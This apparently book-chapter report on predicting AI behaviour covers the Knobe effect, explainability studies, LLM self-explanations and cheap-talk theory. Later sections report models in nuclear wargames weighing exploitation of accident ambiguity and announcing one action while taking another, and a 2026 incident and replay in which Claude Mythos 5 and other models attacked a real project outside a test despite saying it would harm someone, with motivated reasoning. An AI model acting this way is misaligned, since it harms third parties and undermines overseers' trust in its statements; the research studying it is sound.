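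Knobe found the same pattern, now called the *Knobe effect*, in a story about war. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers there, knowing the move will put them in the enemy's line of fire. In this version, 77% of participants said he intentionally put them in the line of fire. When the move instead took soldiers out of the line of fire, only 30% said he did that intentionally.

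Philosophers disagree about whether these answers are mistaken, but the answers can lead to bad forecasts. Someone who concludes that the lieutenant wanted to expose his soldiers, rather than just to take the hill, will expect him to expose them again whenever he can, not only when it helps him capture something. In a crisis, a government that mistakes a rival's indifference to harm for a wish to cause it may similarly expect attacks that would not serve the rival's aims.

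The chairman and lieutenant in Knobe's experiments were people who knew what would happen, so the experiments do not directly show how people judge a malfunctioning AI. But a government that sees the damage from a rival's AI usually does not know whether anyone foresaw it. What the AI is called may also matter, since Dawtry and Callan found that people blamed a "robot" slightly more than a "machine" for the same accident.

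An AI accident could happen because the system malfunctioned, because an operator gave it a careless instruction, or because it worked as designed in a situation nobody expected. In a wargame run by Lamparth and colleagues, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players knew that the weapon had not performed as intended, but China would have had to decide whether to believe that.

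Payne also built accidents into his games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace that action with a more extreme one. The model knew about the accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. Some models considered exploiting this ambiguity. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

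How an opponent should interpret an unexpectedly extreme action depends on the other side's record. Suppose that accidents happen 10% of the time and always push an action beyond what a state announced. If the state otherwise goes beyond its announcements only 5% of the time, the probability that an unexpectedly extreme action was an accident is:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If the state deliberately goes beyond its announcements 60% of the time, the probability falls to about 16%. A state's accidents are therefore easier to mistake for attacks if it often bluffs or does more than it announced.

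The rival's next action is some further evidence. A state that had an accident and wants to avoid war has a reason to pull back and say what happened. But a deliberate attacker can also claim it was an accident, and a state can decide to keep what it gained by accident. Messages and restraint are therefore stronger evidence if faking them would put an attacker at a disadvantage, as it would if the state had to let inspectors examine the weapon or switch off every system of the same type.

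## Explanations of how the system works

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted experts who could analyse a hostile AI quickly. Experts with a copy of a system, or at least plenty of access to it, can use tools that produce explanations of how it behaves. Researchers have tested whether these explanations help people predict a system's behaviour, with mixed results.

### Five kinds of explanation

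Suppose an analyst wants to explain the decisions of an AI seller to a buyer.

| Kind of explanation | Example | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The size of the offer and the stock level affected the reply most, and the buyer's greeting hardly at all | Freedom to send the seller many altered messages |
| Simple rule | If stock is high, the seller accepts offers of at least $32 | The same |
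| Typical cases | This offer most resembles an earlier one of $31, which the seller refused | A model built to decide by comparing cases |
| Reward breakdown | Accepting is worth 6 points for profit and 2 for clearing stock, while holding out is worth 7 for profit | A model trained on separate types of reward |
| Telling moves | Five short exchanges in which a bad reply would have cost the seller most | The seller's own estimates of what each reply is worth, and many simulated negotiations |

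Analysts can produce highlights by deleting or changing one part of an input at a time and measuring how much the output changes. A widely used tool called LIME makes many altered versions of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Hase and Bansal applied it to a classifier that had labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks", which was too small to change the label. Another tool, Anchor, looks for a rule instead, such as a word whose presence nearly guarantees the same label.

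Highlighting single words can hide how the words work together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a model that checks a claim against evidence. If a tool highlights the name "Rodney", the reader cannot tell whether the name itself mattered or its appearance in both texts. Similarly, a buyer who learns that the offer and the stock level both mattered cannot tell whether a low offer succeeds only when stock is high.

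Reward breakdowns apply to systems that learn by trial and error from points they receive, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Such a system estimates the total future reward, *Q*, of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If its developers split the reward into types during training, the estimate becomes a sum of parts:

*Q*(action) = *Q*₁(action) + *Q*₂(action) + …

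In the table, the seller accepts because 6 + 2 is more than 7. If stock ran low and clearing it became worth nothing, the seller would hold out, because 6 is less than 7. A buyer who saw only the totals of 8 and 7 could not predict that change.

### Who can produce them

LIME and Anchor work on any model, but only if the analyst can query it freely. Even then, they are much easier to use on a classifier that gives a probability for each label than on an AI seller that sends one reply. To measure how ten features of an offer affect the chance that the seller accepts it, a buyer would need to test the original offer and ten altered versions. Because replies vary by chance, the buyer would have to run each version about 100 times to bring the margin of error on its acceptance rate down to 10 percentage points. Most sellers would notice the resulting 1,100 negotiations.

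The other kinds of explanation need the developer's cooperation or a copy of the system. A reward breakdown also has to be part of the design from the start. A seller built on a language model may not compute separate reward estimates that could be displayed.

A government facing a rival's military AI usually cannot inspect it. If the rival uses a model with published weights, analysts can study their own copy, but they will not have the rival's instructions, which can affect the system's behaviour more than the model does. A buyer may receive an explanation from the seller's operator, who chooses what to include.

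### Five methods on two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict the outputs of two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions. They predicted a classifier's outputs, studied explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. In tests on new inputs, the explanations covered other examples, so they could not reveal the answers.

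The five methods were LIME, Anchor, typical cases, a short series of edits that would flip the classifier's answer, and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results group the predictions by data, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Changed inputs |
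|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanation | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Typical cases | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that flip the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on income records from about 71% to 82%, and typical cases raised accuracy on changed inputs from about 63% to 73%. Either result could be due to chance, because ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no explanation worked. The experiment also had only about four tests for each combination of method and data, so some of the other methods may have had effects too small for it to detect.

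LIME may have worked better on income records because every record has the same few fields. Someone who learns that education raised one person's predicted income can use that for the next person, but a word that mattered in one review, such as "funny", may not appear in the next. Typical cases helped only when people could see the original input and its explanation. In the test with new inputs, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some found this difficult.

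The typical-cases method also explained a different kind of model, which classifies an input by finding the most similar stored case. Building the classifiers this way reduced accuracy only slightly, from 80.9% to 80.6% on reviews and from 83.5% to 81.9% on income records. A developer who wants customers to be able to predict a system could therefore consider designing it to be explained.

### Why good ratings did not mean better predictions

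Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the classifier had reached its answer. They rated the combination highly on income records (5.1), but it improved their accuracy there by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income records was almost the same. Ratings may therefore be modestly linked to accuracy, but nobody could use them to identify the explanations that worked.

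Sun distinguishes three qualities of explanations that help account for this. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, *plausible* if it makes sense to people, and *useful* if it helps them do something. Ratings like these mostly measure plausibility. A faithful explanation may still not be useful for the case at hand.

An example from Hase and Bansal shows how explanations can fail to help people predict a classifier's output. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its label for an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it labelled negative. Anchor's explanation was that "bittersweet" made a positive label very likely. Even if this was true, it did not apply to the altered review, which did not contain the word.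 LIME gave every highlighted word a weight below 0.04, which suggested that changing a few of them would not change the label. After seeing the explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would separate what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary. The word "bittersweet" is sufficient for a positive label if its presence guarantees one, and necessary if its absence guarantees a negative one. A forecaster who mistakes a sufficient word for a necessary one will expect the label to change whenever the word disappears. A buyer who makes the same mistake could overpay, because a seller that accepts every offer above $32 may also accept some below it.

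### A formula that everyone can see

An alternative to such approximations is to show people the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 people. Participants saw descriptions of flats in New York and a model's estimates of their prices, and some also saw the model's formula. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. The other used eight features. Both versions gave the same rounded estimates for the ordinary flats, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

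In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's estimate for each flat before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula made clearly smaller errors than everyone else. Those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no formula. They could have worked out the estimate with a calculator, but few people can add eight terms in their heads, and the extra numbers seem to have made guessing harder. A forecaster who obtains a complete description of a system should therefore run it on a computer if possible, rather than guess from reading it.

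The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not, although seeing the formula should have made the error easier to notice. The second experiment, which used lower prices, gave the same result.

People who could not see the model's formula guessed that its estimate would be lower than it was, apparently because they assumed it would take the strange layout into account. Their guess was a poor prediction of the model's estimate but a better guess at the price, and it may have kept their own final estimates down. People who could see the formula predicted the model's high estimate more accurately and then stayed closer to it.

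Two further experiments support this account. In the third, people priced every flat themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made little difference to how well they did. People without the warning again did worse when they could see the formula. Seeing how a model works can therefore improve predictions of its output while distracting people from signs that the output is wrong. This distraction matters for a pilot, who must also notice errors, but not for a buyer who only wants to predict what an AI seller will charge.

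### Explaining single moves in a game

Unlike a pricing formula, which is used for one case at a time, a game-playing agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects the next. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that controlled a tank and had to attack one of up to four objects on each map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. The 124 participants had no training in AI. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target and then saw what it attacked. Some also saw an explanation of the decision they had just tried to predict.

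One kind of explanation was a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the inputs that most affect a model's output. To make it, the researchers changed one property of one object, for example turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the agent's estimates changed. The other showed the reward breakdown as a set of bars for each possible target. Participants saw one, both or neither.

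At the end of the session, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. The predictions showed no such pattern. Each of the four groups, including the one given no explanations, predicted several decisions more accurately than the other groups did, and no group's predictions improved during the session.

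At three decisions, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Participants with both explanations were trying to weigh up far more, since the screen could show 24 bars with five saliency maps for each. At four other decisions, at least 75% of participants without explanations were right, so explanations could not improve accuracy much.

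The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy, because destroying a fort earned more reward. The reward bars did seem to help participants see this. On all three maps with an enemy tank, the groups that saw the bars predicted better than the groups that did not. Even so, 77% of all participants were wrong on one of these maps, many because they expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friend. The researchers noticed this pattern while looking through the results, so it needs a separate test.

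Some of what people learned from the bars was true but of little use for predicting the next move. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent expected large penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking enemies. The agent had learned to expect these penalties in training, when it sometimes made random moves. Noticing this improved a description of the agent, but the trained agent avoided attacking friends whenever it had a choice, as most people would have predicted anyway.

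*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps and plain screenshots of the game Pacman were equally helpful for predicting an agent's moves. Tools often make saliency maps by altering individual pixels, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that this can produce images the game never would. The map then shows what the agent responds to in impossible situations, and the viewer can't tell. Anderson and colleagues reduced this problem by altering whole objects. Even a good map shows only that an object matters, so the viewer still has to guess whether it attracts or repels the agent.

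### Summaries of an agent's most telling moves

Instead of explaining single moves, an analyst can show a few well-chosen examples of behaviour. A random sample may be mostly dull, like an hour of a self-driving car in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed choosing the moments when the agent's decision matters most:

importance of a moment = *Q*(best action) − *Q*(worst action)

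Suppose a Pacman agent next to a ghost estimates that it will score another 900 points if it turns away and 100 if it goes straight on. The importance of that moment is the difference, 800. In an empty corridor, where the estimates are 880 and 870, the importance is 10. The program picks the most important moments from 50 simulated games and shows a short clip of each.

Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for different lengths of time, so that they differed in skill. They showed 40 people five clips from each of two agents and paid them a bonus for choosing the better agent. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with the selected clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right about 78% of the time with the selected ones. The opening clips misled people when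 they compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

In a second experiment with 48 people, the selected clips again helped people more than random ones did. A version that avoided similar moments helped people tell apart the two agents closest in skill. Choosing the better agent means predicting which will score more, and people can do that correctly without being able to predict either agent's next move.

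Participants were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the second experiment, people did better with the selected clips than with random ones but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary do not know what it leaves out, so a poor selection can seem as complete as a good one.

The formula for importance works badly when an agent has many options, because one of them is nearly always terrible. An AI seller could give its product away at any moment, so every moment would look important. A badly trained agent may also fail to recognise which moments matter. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), even a good summary can hide differences between agents, because they may act alike at the important moments and still differ greatly in overall ability. A buyer comparing two AI sellers would learn more from cases where they act differently.

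*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined summaries with saliency maps. Choosing the clips well helped people analyse the agents, while adding the maps gave mixed results. In response, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with reward breakdowns. Other summaries don't use clips. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that lists milestones the agent tries to reach, which could help a forecaster who cares more about where the agent is heading than how it gets there.

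The best choice of examples also depends on how people use them. Someone who sees a seller refuse $30 might infer that it wants a high profit and predict its other replies from that goal. Someone else might expect it to repeat what it did in the most similar example. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people use different methods in different contexts, and that matching the examples to the method can improve their predictions.

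More recent work extends these summaries to written descriptions and teams of agents. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read a summary and picked the video it described from three, which showed a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted one and a random one. This test helps detect vague descriptions, such as "the agent explores the room", which could fit all three. Participants did not have to predict what an agent would do in a new room.

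*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of summary of a team's behaviour with an older kind. Its 20 participants rated the new kind slightly more complete but not significantly better in other ways. The older kind showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side, which can mislead people about what the team will do together. Suppose two delivery robots each start by going left 60% of the time, but coordinate so that both go left only 20% of the time. A forecaster who combined their most likely first moves would predict that both go left, and would be wrong 80% of the time.

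### When a language model takes the test

Poché and colleagues used LLMs in place of human forecasters. The LLMs often predicted well without any explanation, and most of their individual predictions stayed the same when they were given one.

The content of an explanation sometimes made little difference. One classifier sorted short biographies by whether the person was a dentist, physician or surgeon. In one set of explanations, words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" counted against the label "dentist", while in another, words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" counted in its favour. The second set looks far more informative, but the LLM that used them scored 71.2% on average with either. It may have relied on information about dentists from its training. Explanations made the clearest difference on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

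One remedy is to hide the category names, so that the LLM has to predict "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", but an explanation can then raise the score just by revealing the name. Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that only matched each hidden label to its real name. These scored higher than every real explanation in the test, even though they contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including an explanation of this kind as a comparison, using several LLMs, and testing on more of the classifier's errors, where knowledge of the task alone is less helpful.

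A developer who chose explanations by their scores with LLMs could therefore pick ones that do nothing for a human buyer.

### Checking an explanation before using it

Suppose an analyst tells a buyer that the seller accepts offers of $32 or more when its stock is high. The buyer can ask three questions before relying on this claim.

1. **Does the explanation state a condition?** This one does, and it implies a definite prediction for an offer of $33. A highlight showing that stock "mattered" does not, because the buyer cannot tell how much stock is enough or what it changes.
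2. **Does the condition cover the new case?** The rule may not apply to an order for ten items, and it implies nothing about low stock. The buyer also may not know the stock level. If there is a 70% chance that it is high, and the seller accepts such offers 95% of the time with high stock and 20% with low stock, the forecast should be 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 73%.
3. **Did anyone measure the benefit on unseen cases?** An analyst who wrote the rule after studying 50 negotiations can easily make it fit those 50. The buyer should ask how well people predicted later negotiations with the rule, and how well they did without it.

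An accurate explanation can make predictions worse when people apply it to cases it doesn't cover. Suppose a rule is right 95% of the time where it applies, but only half the time on large orders. A buyer who stays 95% confident about large orders will have a Brier score of 0.45 on them (lower is better), while one who realises the rule doesn't apply and says 50% will score 0.25.

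## The AI's own account of its behaviour

A buyer who has no analyst to explain an AI seller can ask the seller itself. An LLM will readily give a *self-explanation*, its own account of why it acted or what it will do. The buyer needs no tools or special access to get one, but the account comes from the system the buyer is trying to predict.

### Reasoning, justifications and statements of intent

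Before they answer, many LLMs write out reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The baby-product seller's private remark about signalling seriousness was an example. This reasoning becomes part of the text the model continues, so it can influence the reply.

A justification written after an answer cannot have influenced that answer. If a buyer asks an AI seller why it refused $18 and it blames rising costs, it is giving a reason that fits a refusal already in the conversation. A statement of intent, such as "I will not go below $32", is about the future, so the seller's next moves can prove it wrong. Buyers mostly get justifications and statements of intent, because the operator decides whether anyone sees the AI's reasoning.

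*Do Models Explain Themselves?* found no clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it as guides to a model's other answers. In the study, people used a model's explanation of one answer to infer how it would answer new yes/no questions. With GPT-4, they were right 81% of the time when the explanation came before the answer and 84% when it came after. With GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77%.

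### Useful without being true

A model's explanation of its own behaviour can improve predictions even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose an AI seller says it refused $30 because stock was low. It may not have considered stock when it made the decision, but if it tends to refuse offers when stock is low, the explanation will still help the buyer predict its behaviour.

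Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence for this. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Five other LLMs saw a model's answer and predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

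normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations would eliminate 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The second model had no access to how the first had reached its answer, but its explanation was nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with the replacements. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model could supply. The models' own explanations did better by 2 to 4 percentage points in every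 family, so models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

Explanations can also mislead. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong on 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. Explanations helped least on dilemmas like this (a gain of 6%) and most on diagnosing diabetes (43%).

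Like other explanations, an AI's account of its own behaviour can be persuasive without helping people predict what it will do. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader of this sensible explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said the opposite. When people rated explanations for accuracy and logic, their ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well the explanations predicted the model's other answers.

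### A test with people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used LLMs often, to predict the answers of GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers changed each of 50 yes/no questions in seven ways. Participants saw an original question, GPT-4's answer to it and a changed version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

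LLMs generated three sets of changed questions. The other sets followed fixed rules, such as adding background facts or replacing "Do all birds fly?" with "Do some birds fly?"

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58% | 58% |
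| An "if" clause reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| A related word replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| A weaker or stronger word, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or 14 or 15 more correct answers out of 700 predictions in each phase. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The phase with explanations also came second, so practice could have produced the gain in accuracy and some of the extra confidence. These figures are too weak to support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations improved people's accuracy.

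A rough conversion of the ratings to probabilities shows how much such a rise in confidence could worsen predictions. Suppose that 1 means 50% sure, 5 means 100% sure, and everyone gave the average rating. Confidence would then have risen from about 78% to 92%. The Brier score would have worsened from 0.26 to 0.32, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that applies to the new case. For example, one participant read that a US programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used the eligibility condition to answer a question about how many pupils can count on a lunch. Explanations added little when a changed question was almost the same as the original, because people often predicted the same answer without any help.

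Other explanations drew attention to a detail that did not settle the new question. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth say this plausible detail led the participant away from a correct first guess. Explanations also helped little when the new question changed a condition missing from them. On questions that reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss in both phases.

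### Longer explanations

Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence in an AI's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people LLMs' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

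The researchers also calculated the probability each model assigned to its own answer. They then looked at explanations whose opening words matched that probability, so that a low probability came with uncertain wording. When people read these explanations, their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This experiment measured whether people thought an answer was correct, not whether they could predict what a model would do next. It is still a warning to a buyer, because an operator can easily make a seller's explanations longer or sound more certain, and the buyer cannot see the model's probabilities.

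### Why LLM judges gain more than people

In Hong and Roth's study, two LLMs also predicted the answers. Explanations raised people's accuracy by two percentage points, compared with an average of about 31 for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, and about 15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one.

One reason is that the LLMs could decline to guess, which was scored as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. Explanations made the LLMs decline less often. In one set of questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions where it did guess rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its expected accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, a gain of about 7 points instead of 15, which is still larger than the gain for people.

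The LLMs also had a better starting point. GPT-4 wrote the questions in that set, and people who saw no explanation got only 46% of their predictions right on questions of this type. GPT-4.1 may have known many of the same facts as GPT-4 and reasoned about them in similar ways. LLM predictors tend to do the task themselves, which helps when both systems would give the same answer anyway. Poché and colleagues found that explicitly telling LLM predictors to imitate the other system generally made their predictions worse.

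Shared habits cannot fully explain the gains, because Mayne and colleagues still found them when the predictors came from different model families. Their task may have been easier to explain, because most cases were short profiles with a fixed set of details. Hase and Bansal's participants also benefited from one kind of explanation when they worked with income records, which have a similar format.

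How closely an LLM's judgments match people's also depends on the instructions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but the people were asked what an explanation logically implied and could answer that it implied nothing. In Hong and Roth's test, people had to guess every time, and an LLM judge matched their predictions only about 60% of the time.

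### When the seller gains from being believed

The models in these experiments had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for a model that did. The operator of an AI seller often has such a reason. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make and commits the speaker to nothing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a statement can reveal more when the interests of speaker and listener are more closely aligned.

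Suppose a seller's true minimum is equally likely to be $33 or $30. The buyer asks what it is and, if they believe the answer, offers one dollar more. The table shows the seller's profit above its minimum.

| True minimum | Seller claims $33 | Seller claims $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $33 | $1 (sells at $34) | Nothing (refuses $31) |
| $30 | $4 (sells at $34) | $1 (sells at $31) |

Either seller does better by claiming $33, so a buyer who hears that claim has learned nothing. The probability that the minimum really is $33 remains:

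(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%

A buyer who understands this will ignore the claim. But if something discouraged lying, so that a seller with a $30 minimum claimed $33 only 40% of the time, the claim would raise the probability that the minimum really is $33 from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%.

The buyer may still have reason to believe the same seller about delivery. If the seller knows whether a parcel will arrive on Friday or Monday, and a wrong date would lead to a complaint and a refund, it does best to tell the truth in either case. The buyer can then rely on the date while ignoring the claim about the minimum price.

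An AI's interests often only partly match those of the people it informs, and then a vague statement from it can be credible when an exact one is not. Suppose a supplier's AI knows how many units a shop will need, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The AI wants the shop to order 10 more than it needs, and loses more the further the order is from that target. If the shop believed exact figures, the AI would exaggerate. But it could honestly say whether the need is below or above 30. The shop would then order the middle of the range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If the need were 20, the AI would want an order of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it would say "below". If the need were 50, it would want an order of 60 and say "above".

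Crawford and Sobel assumed a speaker who chooses words to get the best result, and an LLM may not do this. In the house-price negotiations, LLMs acting as sellers often revealed their minimum price against their instructions, so buyers learned more from their statements than the theory predicts. But in Payne's nuclear games, models sometimes announced one action and took another. The theory is most useful for deciding which of a system's statements to doubt when there is no record yet of how that system behaves.

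### Saying that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

A model's statements can also be a poor guide to its actions when it has no clear reason to deceive the person asking. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

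Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. During a long task, a model may replace the record of its earlier work with a summary and continue from there. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the person who ran the project was real and not part of the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about that person and about what the test allowed.

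With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Its answers changed with the evidence but its behaviour did not, so a forecaster who took "this would harm someone" to mean "I will not do it" would have been wrong every time. The question was about the situation, and a correct answer to it did not establish what the model planned to do.

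When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Even those 3 attacks are worrying, but knowing about the instruction would have helped a forecaster far more than knowing the model's opinion of the attack.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked after giving similar answers. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three of them. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment, so it might behave differently elsewhere. The replay also simulated only one type of task, and the models sometimes suspected that it was a simulation.

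The models' reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the person was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it inferred that an AI ran the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this *motivated reasoning* and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they knew too little about the training to be sure.

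A model's reasoning can still reveal something that its conduct does not. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, so a forecast based only on the number of attacks would have been the same for both. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models that cite obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier.

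### Keeping a record of statements and acts

A buyer can check an AI seller's statements, like its displays of emotion, by recording what the seller does next. Suppose a buyer has recorded 40 offers from the same seller, which called 20 of them final.

| What the seller said | Lowered its price afterwards | Forecast for next time |
|---|---|---|
| "This is my final offer" | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Nothing about the offer being final | 18 of 20 | 90% |

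The statement was usually false but still useful. A buyer who ignored it would forecast a 75% chance of a lower price and have an expected Brier score of about 0.19. Using the statement improves the score to about 0.17. This comparison needs the cases without the statement, because a buyer who recorded only the "final" offers would see 12 broken promises and might conclude that the statement was uninformative.

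Forty cases are barely enough to distinguish 60% from 90%, because the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points. An update to the model could also make the whole record out of date.

The record also has to come from situations like the one being predicted. Mythos 5 gave sound answers to many direct questions, but those answers did not predict what it would do in the middle of a long task. Similarly, a seller that has told the truth about 50 delivery dates may never have had anything to gain by lying. The buyer should keep a separate record of the seller's claims about minimum prices, because lying about those would get the seller a higher price.

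## Practice, feedback and deliberate tests

A buyer who records what an AI seller says and does learns more from some kinds of experience than from others. The buyer can watch the seller deal with other customers, negotiate with it and see the results, practise on cases where it fails, or choose offers that test a specific idea about it.

| Kind of experience | What the buyer can learn | What the buyer may never see |
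|---|---|---|
| Watching other negotiations | How often the seller gives its usual replies | Its response to offers that nobody makes |
| Negotiating and seeing the results | Which of the buyer's own habits work | The results of offers the buyer doesn't make |
| Practising on known failures | How to recognise and catch those failures | Failures of other kinds |
| Choosing a diagnostic test | Which of several ideas about the seller fits best | Any explanation the buyer hasn't thought of |

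Someone who only watches a system never has to commit to a prediction, so they can hold on to a wrong idea through many examples. Playing against the system gives them more feedback, because each wrong prediction puts them at a disadvantage.

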